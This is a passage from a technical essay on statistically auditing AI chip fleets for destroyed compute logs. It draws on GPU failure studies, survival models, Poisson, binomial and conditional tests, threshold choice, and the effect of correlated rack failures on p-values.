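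Min and colleagues couldn't model failures among GPUs from 2016 onwards because too few of them failed. They warn that pooling these with the older GPUs would be misleading, because the two batches seemed to fail for different reasons. Zimmer and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap in failure rates. After the operators had replaced about half of the GPUs, the 9,188 old ones were failing at a rate of five a day and the 9,500 new ones at one a day, which works out at 20% and 4% a year. The new GPUs were also younger, so these two rates don't show how much of the gap is due to a better batch and how much is due to age.

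None of these patterns looks much like the bathtub curve. Titan's hazard was lowest near the start and climbed steeply at an age when the curve would still be flat. Hard disks don't seem to follow the curve either. In *Disk failures in the real world*, Schroeder and Gibson (2007) examined replacement records for about 100,000 disks and found no significant early peak. Replacement rates grew with age, although engineers often assume wear-out begins only after five years. One customer also replaced 11,000 disks after a lubricant broke down, but these replacements do not appear as failures in the data.

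In a fleet that aged like Titan, a large share of new chips would lower the expected count. The auditor therefore needs a curve of failure rate by age for the chip model in use, and should keep checking it for as long as the chips are in service. The auditor should also record each chip's batch, which a manufacturer can usually look up from the serial number.

### Separating age, position and cause

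The Titan studies used several standard methods that an auditor could borrow. The simplest is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which gives the estimated share of units still working at each age, even when many leave service before they fail. If one of 100 running GPUs fails, estimated survival drops to 99%. If 49 working GPUs are then removed and one of the remaining 50 fails, the estimate drops by a fiftieth, to about 97%. The 49 removed GPUs count as survivors until their removal and are excluded from the calculation after that.

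This assumes that units that leave are no more likely to fail than those that stay. That was untrue on Titan, where the operators replaced GPUs that Nvidia had identified as likely to fail based on their age, location and exposure to heat. Nvidia's predictions were over 90% accurate at the peak. Removing the GPUs most likely to fail lowers the observed failure rate, so the published curves probably understate the risk of failure in older GPUs. An operator under audit could cause the same bias by retiring suspect chips early, even without intending to mislead anyone.

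Cox regression, which Ostrouchov and colleagues also used, estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the hazard:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the hazard of a reference chip, each *x* is a characteristic such as position in the rack, and each *β* measures its effect. The method allows *h*<sub>0</sub> to change with age in any way. An auditor could apply the multipliers from one fleet to a baseline from another, provided the characteristics have the same effect in both.

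Once a GPU has fallen off the bus, its first failure can no longer be a double-bit error, so the two types of failure are competing risks. Min and colleagues modelled them together. This would suit an auditor, because different faults may destroy logs at different rates. The auditor can estimate the chance of each type of failure, multiply it by the share of such failures that destroy the log, and add up the results.

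Min and colleagues modeled GPU lifetimes with Weibull curves and let each GPU's position lengthen or shorten its expected life. For off-the-bus failures, the shape parameter was about 5, which means that doubling a GPU's age multiplied its hazard by 16. Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked cages, with the cooling at the bottom. GPUs in the bottom cage lasted almost twice as long before falling off the bus as those in the top cage. Because the hazard rises so steeply with age, this means their hazard was about 28 times lower at the same age.

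The model also allowed for differences between cabinets, with neighbouring cabinets tending to resemble each other. Including these spatial effects clearly improved the fit. Cabinets where GPUs fell off the bus early nearly always had early double-bit failures too. Lifetimes were shorter in the rows near a wall, where heat may have escaped less easily.

Two newer papers analyse the same 19,319 GPUs. One of them, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025), covers only off-the-bus failures. Its Kaplan-Meier curves also show the top cage failing fastest. Clark, Min and colleagues then tested whether cabinets resembled each other because they were close together in the room or on the network. A model with both distances fitted far better than one with physical distance alone. The network result may reflect workload, because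 Titan's scheduler tended to place each job on a block of neighbouring nodes, but the data do not directly measure each GPU's workload.

The other paper, *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026), introduces a neural network that predicts the hazard for each kind of failure over short intervals of age. The network mostly predicted Titan's failures better than two rival networks, and it again gave the top cage the highest risk. A neural network can pick up combinations of position and age that a simpler model would miss, but the parties to an agreement may find it hard to check, whereas they can verify a table of multipliers by hand.

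The three analyses all studied Titan, so they are not independent confirmations. Titan's hardware dates from 2012 to 2019, was air-cooled, and included GPU cards with an unusual defect. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) found no relationship between a server's height in the cabinet and its number of double-bit errors on Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, which had water-cooled GPUs. An auditor who applied Titan's cage effect to a modern liquid-cooled rack could be allowing for heat that its chips are not exposed to.

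### Evidence that heavy use raises failure rates

There is less direct evidence that heavy use wears out chips than there is about the effect of age. Oles and colleagues have some of the most detailed data, with power and temperature readings taken every second from Summit's 27,756 V100 GPUs. In the 15 minutes before a double-bit error, the range of a GPU's power draw was on average 33 watts wider than at random moments. This was the only one of 90 measurements that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Temperature had little or no effect of its own.

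Oles and colleagues also conclude that heavy use over a GPU's lifetime makes it more prone to errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two measures of lifetime use had p-values of 0.011 and 0.016, both above the corrected threshold of 0.00057. They multiply the two to get 0.00018 and argue that the measures pass together. But the product of two p-values is not a p-value, because it is small too often by chance. Fisher's method, the usual correction, gives about 0.0017, which is still above the threshold.

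A Cox regression on the same data linked five combinations of user and project to a higher risk of errors, and at least four of the five ran programs that mix high- and low-precision arithmetic. The analysis covered 270 combinations, so a few could have stood out by chance. Most GPUs with a double-bit error stayed in service, so even if the link between workload and errors is real, more errors would not mean proportionally more missing logs.

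*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs that ByteDance used to train large language models and that sometimes produced wrong results without reporting an error. Burn-in caught only about 25% of these faults. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% at around one year. Once a GPU started making these errors, it usually made more of them over time, sometimes until it failed permanently. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that long periods of intensive computing had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

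These percentages are not hazards, because calculating a hazard requires the number of GPUs that had reached each age. The study shows that faults can appear late, but it has no comparison group of lightly used GPUs, so it does not measure how much heavy use contributes. When a GPU makes calculation errors, its log may still be readable. For an auditor, the main lesson is that a chip that passes burn-in can still develop faults in its first year.

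Older records from Los Alamos National Laboratory show how much failure rates can vary within one cluster. El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, studied nine years of outages on ten clusters. For two of the clusters, they had records of which jobs ran on which nodes. In each of the three largest clusters, node 0 failed far more often than the rest. Its failure rate was 19 times the average in one cluster and more than 30 times the average in another. Failure rates still differed among the remaining nodes. Unequal use could produce such differences, but so could faulty parts or a poor location. El-Sayed and Schroeder also found that one failure often leads to others, which makes the causes harder to separate.

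Since no source gives a reliable multiplier for the effect of heavy use on the loss rate, the auditor can calculate how large it would have to be to raise the expected count from 72 to 100. It would have to be 1.8 if half of the example fleet was heavily used, or 4.9 if only a tenth was. An operator who blames workload should be able to show a difference of that size in fleets that nobody suspects.

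### The danger of adjusting too much

Every adjustment gives the operator another way to explain missing logs, so an auditor has to be careful with any covariate (a characteristic used for adjustment) that the operator reports or controls.

Workload is the clearest example. Suppose the auditor accepts that heavily used chips lose their logs twice as often, and lets the operator report which chips those are. An operator who lists half the fleet raises the expected count from 72 to 108, and can then destroy 36 logs without showing an excess. The report might be true, since chips on a forbidden training run are likely to be among the busiest in the fleet. Adjusting for use would then make the largest allowance for the chips whose logs the operator most wants to lose.

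Age and position are harder to fake, but the operator still decides which chips do which work. From July 2017, Titan's operators steered the largest jobs towards newer and more reliable GPUs because a single failure can stop a job running on thousands of nodes. An operator with something to hide could instead put a forbidden run on the chips with the highest expected losses, such as brand-new ones if the model assumes many early failures. In the example, the new chips have an allowance of 54 losses. If they actually fail at the mature rate, hardware failure will cause only 18 losses, so the operator could destroy 36 logs without exceeding the allowance.

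Fitting the adjustment to the fleet under suspicion is even worse. Suppose the operator destroyed 28 of the 100 missing logs, all from two racks. If the auditor estimates a separate loss rate for every rack from the same quarter's data, the rates for those two racks will count the destroyed logs as hardware failures. The expected count will then equal the observed count of 100, and the ratio will be exactly 1, as it would be however many logs the operator destroyed. The multipliers, like the baseline rate, have to come from data outside that fleet.

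The safest covariates are those the auditor can verify and the operator could not change after the forbidden work began. A chip's manufacturing batch and installation date meet both conditions if the auditor holds the register. Its position does too if inspectors record it at each reading, so nobody can later claim a missing chip sat in the hottest part of the rack. Power readings could support a claim of heavy use, but only if they come from meters the operator can't alter.

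As with the baseline, the auditor should fix the covariates and multipliers before the reading, then report the ratio with and without the less trustworthy ones. If 100 missing logs exceed the expected count only when the auditor ignores workload, the auditor should next check the workload claim.

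## Testing the count when failures are independent

The auditor expected 72 missing logs and found 100, and now needs to know how often an honest operator would lose at least that many by chance. The calculation is short if chips fail independently and the auditor knows the baseline exactly. In practice, chips sometimes fail in groups, which requires a separate correction, and the baseline is always an estimate, which requires a different test.

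### The binomial and Poisson tests

Suppose all 14,400 chips are mature, so that each has the same 0.5% chance of losing its log in a quarter. The number of missing logs then follows the binomial formula used earlier for the 400-chip site. For *n* chips, a baseline rate *b* and an observed count *O*, the p-value is the total probability of every count from *O* upwards:

P(*X* ≥ *O*) = Σ<sub>*k*=*O*…*n*</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *b*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

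If hardware failure were the only cause of missing logs, a fleet of this size would lose 100 or more in about one of every 1,000 quarters, a probability of 0.0010.

The Poisson test needs only the expected count *E*:

P(*X* ≥ *O*) = 1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0…*O*−1</sub> e<sup>−*E*</sup> *E*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!.

With *E* = 72, the Poisson test gives a p-value of 0.00103, against 0.00100 for the binomial. The two agree closely whenever losses are rare, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, 72 here, while the binomial variance is *nb*(1 − *b*), or 71.64. The Poisson test's larger variance gives a slightly larger p-value for a clear excess, which favours the operator. The gap widens when losses are common. If 40 old chips had gone unread for years and each had a 20% chance of losing its log, the auditor would expect eight missing logs. Finding 14 would have a p-value of 1.9% under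 the binomial and 3.4% under the Poisson. In that case, the auditor should use the binomial.

The Poisson test is the more convenient of the two for a fleet of mixed ages, because the auditor can use the sum of the chips' individual loss probabilities as the expected count. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the chips are new and the expected count is 108, the p-value for 100 missing logs is 0.79.

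A popular shortcut is to divide the excess by the square root of the expected count and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. Here that gives 28/√72, or 3.3 standard deviations, and a p-value of 0.0005, half the correct figure. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, compared the formulas physicists and astronomers use to test whether a detector has counted more events than the background would produce. They found that most of the poor approximations overstate the evidence. Any spreadsheet can do the exact sum, so an auditor has no reason to use the shortcut.

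Both tests are one-sided: they add up only the probabilities of high counts. Destroying logs can only raise the number missing, so a low count is no evidence of concealment. Half of a two-sided test's false alarms would come from fleets with unusually few losses, and the test would be less likely to catch a real excess. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-sided test that Microsoft's engineers chose for their Azure cloud service, to check whether machines that have received new software fail more often than machines that have not. The auditor should still look into a count far below 72, because it suggests that the baseline is too high, which could let the operator hide losses in later quarters.

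### Testing a sample

An auditor who reads only some of the chips can use the same binomial formula, replacing the fleet size with the sample size. The sample can be small. Shavit calculates that, for an operator with 100,000 chips, about 60 random inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run on the scale projected for a trillion-parameter model.

Suppose the auditor of the example fleet picks 60 chips at random and finds three logs missing. The expected number is 0.3, and the p-value is 0.0035 (0.0036 with the Poisson formula). This is strong evidence of an excess, but it depends on only three missing logs, so a mistake about any one of them matters a lot. If one of the three chips turned up in a repair shop, the p-value for the remaining two would be 0.037.

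The sample gives only a rough estimate of the excess. Three missing logs out of 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate from 1% to 14%, or between about 150 and 2,000 missing logs across the fleet. The obvious next step is to read the other 14,340 chips and test their count separately against the 71.7 losses expected from hardware failure.

Auditors do not pick the same chip twice, and textbooks often say that sampling without replacement requires a different formula, the hypergeometric distribution. Whether it does here depends on the hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that each chip had an independent 0.5% chance of losing its log, the binomial formula is exact for any random sample, even one that covers half the fleet, because each chip in the sample had that same chance. The auditor needs the hypergeometric when the hypothesis fixes the total number of missing logs, as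 it does when the operator has declared a total and the auditor wants to check it. If *M* of *N* logs are missing, the chance that a sample of *s* chips contains exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = C(*M*, *k*) × C(*N* − *M*, *s* − *k*) / C(*N*, *s*).

Suppose the operator of the 400-chip site declares four missing logs, and the auditor reads a random 200 chips and finds all four among them. The hypergeometric p-value is 6.2%, whereas a binomial calculation with a 1% loss rate gives 14.2%. If the auditor found five, the declaration would certainly be false, yet the binomial p-value would still be 5.2%.

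The difference between the hypergeometric and binomial p-values shrinks when the sample is a small part of the fleet. If the operator of the 14,400 chips had declared 72 missing logs and the auditor found three in a sample of 60, the hypergeometric p-value would be 0.0033 and the binomial 0.0035. Shavit's sample-size formula also treats the draws as independent, which makes it slightly cautious at small sites. If 40 of 400 chips carry evidence, a sample of 22 misses all of them 9.2% of the time, while the formula gives 9.8%.

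### Comparing two counts

So far we have treated the 0.5% as known. A real auditor would have estimated it from another fleet, which may have had more or fewer losses than usual by chance.

Suppose 4,000 chips under audit lost 40 logs in a quarter (1.0%), while 10,000 comparable chips elsewhere, whose operator has nothing to hide, lost 50 (0.5%). An auditor who treated the 0.5% rate as exact would expect 20 losses among the 4,000 chips, and the Poisson p-value for 40 losses would be 0.00005.

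The standard way to allow for chance in both counts is the conditional test, which Przyborowski and Wilenski proposed in 1940. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004) retell its original example in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*. A buyer of clover seed has a sample drawn before shipping, and it contains no seeds of the weed dodder. A sample of equal weight drawn on arrival contains three. If the sack was equally contaminated both times, each of the three weed seeds was equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the chance that all three turned up in the later one is (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. The buyer can calculate this without knowing how much dodder the sack contained.

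The same reasoning works for chips. Let *X* be the losses in the audited fleet, with exposure *t*<sub>1</sub>, and *Y* the losses in the comparison fleet, with exposure *t*<sub>2</sub>. Under the null hypothesis both fleets lose logs at the same unknown rate *λ*, so *X* and *Y* are Poisson counts with means *λt*<sub>1</sub> and *λt*<sub>2</sub>, and their total is a Poisson count with mean *λ*(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>). Given that the total is *m*, the chance that *x* of the losses fell in the audited fleet is the probability of the two separate counts divided by the probability of the total:

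P(*X* = *x* | *X* + *Y* = *m*) = [e<sup>−*λt*<sub>1</sub></sup>(*λt*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*x*</sup>/*x*!] × [e<sup>−*λt*<sub>2</sub></sup>(*λt*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*m*−*x*</sup>/(*m*−*x*)!] ÷ [e<sup>−*λ*(*t*<sub>1</sub>+*t*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>(*λ*(*t*<sub>1</sub>+*t*<sub>2</sub>))<sup>*m*</sup>/*m*!].

The exponentials cancel, and so does every power of *λ*. What remains is a binomial probability,

C(*m*, *x*) *ρ*<sup>*x*</sup> (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*m*−*x*</sup>, with *ρ* = *t*<sub>1</sub> / (*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>).

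In the example there are 90 losses altogether, and the audited fleet has 4,000 of the 14,000 chips, so *ρ* is 2/7. On average 25.7 of the 90 losses would fall in the audited fleet. The chance of 40 or more is 0.00096. This is still strong evidence, but the p-value is 18 times larger than the one that treated the baseline as known. (Fisher's exact test, which applies the hypergeometric formula to the 90 losses and so allows for the fact that a chip can lose its log only once, gives 0.00093.)

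The correction matters more when the comparison data are thin. In the running example, the p-value for 100 missing logs depends on how much data supports the expected 72:

| Where the 0.5% comes from | p-value for 100 missing logs |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.0010 |
| 720 losses among 144,000 chips | 0.0018 |
| 72 losses among 14,400 chips | 0.020 |
| 18 losses among 3,600 chips | 0.12 |

An auditor who ran a trial fleet as large as the audited one would therefore report a p-value of 2%, not 0.1%. With a trial fleet a quarter of that size, the auditor would have no case, although the estimated rate and the observed count are the same in every row. Treating the estimate as exact leaves out the possibility that the trial fleet happened to lose fewer logs than usual.

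The conditional test never flags honest operators more often than its nominal rate, provided the counts are Poisson, but it flags both honest and dishonest operators less often than it could. In one case with very low counts, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that a nominal 5% test had a true false alarm rate of only 0.8%. Their alternative, the E-test, estimates the common rate from both samples and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ at least as much as the observed pair. It detects real differences more often than the conditional test, and its false alarm rate stays close to the nominal rate, occasionally exceeding it by a negligible amount. On the clover seeds, it gives a two-sided p-value of 8.8%, against 25% for the conditional test. The E-test might help an auditor a lot when comparing three losses with none, but it helps little when comparing 40 with 50, because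 the two tests converge as the counts grow.

### The gamma-Poisson alternative

The conditional test needs a comparison count, which an auditor often doesn't have. In the running example, the baseline is a failure rate from Meta multiplied by a separate guess at the share of failures that destroy the log. A Bayesian calculation can use this baseline because it starts from a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and that distribution doesn't have to come from a single count.

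The usual choice for the rate is a gamma distribution with shape *a*, exposure *b* and mean *a*/*b*. Idaho National Laboratory's definitions of reliability terms list the gamma as the conjugate distribution for Poisson data, which means the distribution is still a gamma after the auditor updates it with new observations. If the auditor sees *r* more losses in exposure *T*, the shape becomes *a* + *r* and the exposure becomes *b* + *T*.

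To predict the number of losses *y* in a new exposure *t*, the auditor averages the Poisson formula over all the rates that the gamma distribution allows. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(*y*) = [Γ(*a* + *y*) / (Γ(*a*) *y*!)] × (*b*/(*b* + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup> × (*t*/(*b* + *t*))<sup>*y*</sup>,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Its mean is *at*/*b*, and its variance is larger than the mean by a factor of 1 + *t*/*b*. That factor represents the uncertainty in the baseline. It is close to 1 when the comparison exposure is much greater than the exposure under test.

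For the 4,000 chips, suppose the auditor starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, and adds the 50 losses in 10,000 chips. The gamma distribution then has a shape of 51 and an exposure of 10,000. The predicted number of losses has a mean of 20.4 and a variance of 28.6, and the chance of 40 or more is 0.00096. This equals the p-value from the conditional test. Cousins and colleagues prove that the two always coincide with a flat prior, even though the Bayesian method averages over possible rates and the conditional test eliminates the rate. The Bayesian figure therefore also has a guaranteed false alarm rate.

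With a prior proportional to 1/*λ*, another common way of expressing ignorance, the probability changes slightly, to 0.00074. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (Doi, 2016) uses this prior to calculate the probability that one Poisson rate is higher than another. In the example, it gives a 99.93% chance that the audited fleet's loss rate is higher than the comparison fleet's. Doi proves that this figure would equal one minus the conditional p-value, 99.90%, if the comparison fleet had lost one more log. The auditor should not report it as the probability of concealment, because a difference in loss rates could have an innocent cause.

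Doi also describes a prior that gives past data less than full weight, which is useful when the comparison fleet is similar but not identical to the audited one. With the same flat prior, counting the 50 losses in 10,000 chips at half weight, as 25 losses in 5,000, raises the probability of 40 or more losses from 0.00096 to 0.0041. No formula gives the right weight, so the parties would have to agree on one in advance.

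The same method can account for error in the patchwork baseline, which gave the expected count of 72. The baseline's relative error was 27% when the auditor examined 30 dead chips and 13% when it examined 220. A gamma distribution with relative error *c* has a shape of 1/*c*<sup>2</sup>, or about 14 and 59 in these two cases. With a mean of 72, the chance of 100 or more missing logs is 10% with 30 dead chips examined and 2.1% with 220.

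### Fixing the threshold in advance

An auditor should turn the threshold into a number of missing logs and give that number to the operator before reading anything. For the example fleet, with the baseline treated as known, the binomial formula gives these:

| Nominal threshold | Flag the fleet at | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87 missing logs | 4.7% |
| 1% | 93 missing logs | 0.97% |
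| 0.1% | 101 missing logs | 0.07% |

The 100 missing logs in the example have a p-value of 0.1005%, so they would easily exceed the 1% threshold but fall one log short of the 0.1% threshold. An auditor who had not yet chosen a threshold would be strongly tempted to round the p-value down to 0.1%, and an operator to insist on the stricter threshold.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the count also changes the false alarm rate. Suppose an auditor finds 92 missing logs, with a p-value of 1.3%, and reports that the fleet failed a test at the 2% level. If the auditor would have used the 5% level after finding 87, the true false alarm rate is 4.7%, not the reported 2%.

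If the baseline is an estimate, the threshold also has to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. When the expected 72 comes from a trial fleet of the same size that lost 72 logs, the conditional test at the 1% level requires 104 missing logs instead of 93. The auditor can calculate this threshold before counting the missing logs because the trial is already over.

All of these rates assume the Poisson or binomial model is right, and Pandey and colleagues concede that a Poisson process is almost never a good model for real data. They prove that if failures follow another distribution, the actual false alarm rate will differ from the nominal one. But they also show that the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections depends on the test's cut-off and how failures actually behave, not on the distribution used to calculate the p-value. An auditor with many quarters of data from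 honest fleets could therefore keep the same test and adjust the cut-off until it flagged 1% of those quarters. Until someone collects such data for missing logs, the auditor has to calculate the cut-off from a model and correct it for grouped failures.

The parties should write down the test's formula and the dates it covers, along with the baseline and the counting rules, because changing the formula or the dates can move the p-value across a fixed threshold.

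### Errors that change the result

Mistakes in the inputs can matter more than the choice of formula, and it is easy to divide by the wrong exposure. Suppose the 10,000 comparison chips lost their 50 logs in one month, while the 4,000 audited chips lost their 40 in a quarter. The comparison fleet's rate is then 1.5% a quarter, higher than the audited fleet's 1.0%. The audited fleet has 12,000 of the 22,000 chip-months, so it would be expected to have about 49 of the 90 losses if both fleets lost logs at the same rate. It had only 40, so the apparent excess disappears.

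Microsoft had a similar problem with Azure. It used to track the total time that customers' virtual machines were out of service, a figure that grows with the number of machines even if reliability stays the same. Pandey and colleagues describe its replacement, interruptions per 100 machine-years, where machine-years include only the time that machines are running. An auditor whose baseline is failures per year of operation should also count only running time. If 3,600 of the 14,400 chips spent the quarter switched off in a storeroom, the expected count falls from 72 to 54.

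Counting a chip twice can be just as misleading. A dead chip might appear in both the data centre's list and the repairer's, or an auditor might count a log that was already missing last quarter as a new loss. If 14 of the 100 entries were duplicates, the fleet would have 86 missing logs and the p-value would be 5.8%, not 0.1%. Auditors can prevent both mistakes by matching every entry to a serial number on the register and recording the quarter in which each log first went missing.

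Choosing the period after seeing the data is harder to guard against. At a threshold of 93, an honest operator's fleet has a 0.97% chance of being flagged in any given quarter, but an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in the 12 quarters of a three-year period. An auditor who picks the worst quarter and reports its p-value as if it were the only quarter examined would understate the probability of seeing such a count by chance.

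Hospitals face the same difficulty when a cluster of deaths leads to an accusation. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) examines cases in which investigators suspect a nurse or doctor of killing patients but do not yet know whether there was a crime. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases*, such suspicions often arise from a surprising series of events, such as an unusual number of deaths among one professional's patients. If that series prompted the investigation, its rarity is poor evidence of guilt, because among thousands of innocent professionals a few will have such a run by chance.

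If one quarter stands out and makes an auditor suspicious, the auditor should therefore treat it only as a reason to look further, and run the formal test on data that did not prompt the suspicion. That could be the next quarter's count, with the same 72 expected losses and the threshold already agreed.

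## Allowing for failures that come in groups

The p-value of 0.001 for 100 missing logs depends on chips failing independently. But every chip in the example fleet shares a rack with 71 others, and an honest operator could lose as many logs to one coolant leak in an afternoon as the auditor expects to be missing in a quarter. If accidents like this happen from time to time, a count of 100 is less surprising than the Poisson formula implies.

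### What chips share

Chips in the same rack usually share power supplies, switches and coolant pipes. A power feed or a cooling loop may serve ten racks, and the whole fleet may run one version of the firmware. Chips from one production batch can have the same defect wherever the operator installs them.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, expect newer systems like Nvidia's GB200, which links up to 72 GPUs, to be repaired by the rack instead of by the server. An operator might then send away 72 chips because one had failed. The auditor should read the logs from the 71 working chips before the rack leaves.

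One failed chip can also hold up the others. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a training job that ties GPUs together in groups of 64 can lose nearly 10% of its throughput when only one GPU in a thousand is unavailable. The healthy GPUs still keep their logs. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes a fault that could do more harm. If some of a rack's switches reboot during certain workloads, GPUs may stop responding to resets until someone cuts and restores power to the rack. Cutting the power would erase any logs in volatile memory on all 72 chips at once.

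### Evidence that failures come in groups

Wang, Zhang and Xu, in *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?*, analysed more than 290,000 failure tickets issued between 2012 and 2016 for hundreds of thousands of servers. If components failed at random, each day of the week would have about the same number of failures. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts stray from their expected values, rejected this at the 1% level for every class of component. Failures were also uneven across the hours of the day. In 60% of the data centres, the same kind of test rejected, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that a server's position in the rack made no difference.

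Busy hours and staff routines may explain part of this. Such cycles hardly affect a quarterly audit, because every quarter contains about the same number of Mondays and midnights. Batches of failures do affect it. Wang and colleagues found 200 or more hard drive failures on 22.5% of days. On the night of 16 November 2015, over 5,000 servers, 32% of those in one product line, reported failing drives. Monitoring software detected 99% of these failures between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. The reports were warnings from the drives' self-monitoring, so many of the drives may still have been readable. Operators replaced about 1,600 drives and retired the other 4,000 or so, which were out of warranty. The cause was still unknown when Wang and colleagues presented their results in 2017.

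El-Sayed and Schroeder measured how much one failure raises the chance of another nearby. In seven of the Los Alamos clusters, a node had a 2.04% chance of failing in a random week, but a 4.6% chance in the week after another node in its rack had failed. After a failure anywhere in the same cluster, the chance was 2.68%, a rise too small to be statistically significant. The increase was largest for failures of the same type. An environmental failure, such as a power cut, made another one in the same rack about 170 times as likely within a week.

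*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues) covers a year of outages in tens of Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. It treats failures as one burst if each began within two minutes of the one before. About 37% of failures belonged to a burst of two or more machines, whereas an unrelated failure had only an 8% chance of being counted in one.

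To see whether a burst was concentrated in a few racks, they counted the pairs of failed machines that shared a rack. If *k<sub>i</sub>* machines fail in rack *i*, the score is

*S* = Σ *k<sub>i</sub>*(*k<sub>i</sub>* − 1)/2.

Four failures in one rack and one in another score 6, while two failures in one rack and one in each of three others score 1. Ford and colleagues then compared each burst's score with those of random bursts of the same size, on a scale where random bursts average 0.5 and the most concentrated ones approach 1. Every burst of more than 40 machines reached at least 0.9 on this scale. Some concentrated bursts were unrelated to a rack's power or network and could have come from a bad batch of components or a new software version.

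Small groups of bad machines can have a similar effect. Kokolis and colleagues followed two of Meta's research clusters, which had 24,000 A100 GPUs in total, for 11 months. In the larger cluster, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. The rate also tended to rise when Meta added a new health check, because the check revealed a problem that had probably existed already. An auditor who compares one quarter with another should therefore ask whether the monitoring changed in between.

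These studies count outages or warnings, not lost logs, and the counts can differ greatly. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (Lu, 2013) describes a day on which 501 of a cluster's 520 nodes went down, when the average was 30 outages a day. A software fault caused the outages, and the nodes were back within 15 minutes. Logs in durable storage would have survived. The studies give an auditor good reason to expect grouping, but they don't measure how strong it will be among missing logs.

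### Faults that strike at a fixed running time

Firmware can make devices fail together even if they share no power or cooling. NCSC Ireland's *HPE Advisory* (2019) warned that some solid-state drives would fail and lose their data after 32,768 hours of operation (about three years and nine months). That number is 2<sup>15</sup>, which suggests that a counter overflowed. A bulletin reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020) describes a similar fault at 40,000 hours. Drives that entered service at the same time would probably fail at nearly the same time, and nobody could recover the data. HPE has released corrected firmware for both faults.

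AI chips have also had faults that appear after a set running time. According to NVIDIA's *Improvements*, an overflow in the firmware of its 72-GPU racks could hang the GPUs after about 67 days of continuous running, until a later release fixed it. Google Cloud's *Known issues* recommends resetting B200 GPUs at least every 60 days, because firmware problems can begin after 65 days. If an operator restarted a whole fleet on the first day of a quarter, every chip with this fault could hang about three weeks before the next reading. A reset clears the hang, so a log in durable storage should survive.

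A storage fault is more dangerous for an audit. Salpekar and colleagues trace a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a firmware bug that switched drives to read-only mode. A log on such a drive might still be readable, but the chip could not write new entries to it.

Dated faults are easy to check. If an operator blames one, the auditor can look up the firmware version and running hours of each device that held a missing log, then look for devices with the same version and hours whose logs survived.

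### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how strongly failures are correlated among chips in the same group. It is 0 if the chips fail independently and 1 if they always survive or fail together. We can calculate how *r* affects the count by assigning each chip a value of 1 if its log is missing and 0 otherwise. With a baseline rate *b*, this value has a variance of *b*(1 − *b*).

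The variance of a rack's total is the sum of its chips' variances, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of chips. A rack of *m* chips has *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, each with a covariance of *rb*(1 − *b*), so

Var(rack) = *mb*(1 − *b*) + *m*(*m* − 1)*rb*(1 − *b*) = *mb*(1 − *b*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. If racks are independent of one another, their variances add, so the variance of the fleet's count grows by the same factor.

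With 72 chips per rack and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 71 × 0.05, or 4.55. The count's standard deviation rises from 8.5 to 18.1, so an excess of 28 is only 1.6 standard deviations. The p-value rises from about 0.001 to about 0.07. The table uses the negative binomial distribution for every row except the first.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Standard deviation of the count | p-value for 100 missing logs |
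|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.71 | 11.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 13.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 4.55 | 18.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 8.10 | 24.1 | 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the auditor would need about 120 missing logs, up from 93, to flag the fleet at the 1% level, so the test would miss more concealment.

Weak correlation in a large group can matter as much as stronger correlation in a small one. If a cooling loop serves ten racks, a correlation of only 0.005 among its 720 chips gives a design effect of 4.6. For firmware that runs on all 14,400 chips, a correlation of 0.00025 gives the same design effect. The auditor can't detect a fleet-wide correlation from one quarter's data, because the fleet is a single group with nothing to compare it with. Detecting it takes data from many quarters or several fleets.

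### Testing for overdispersion

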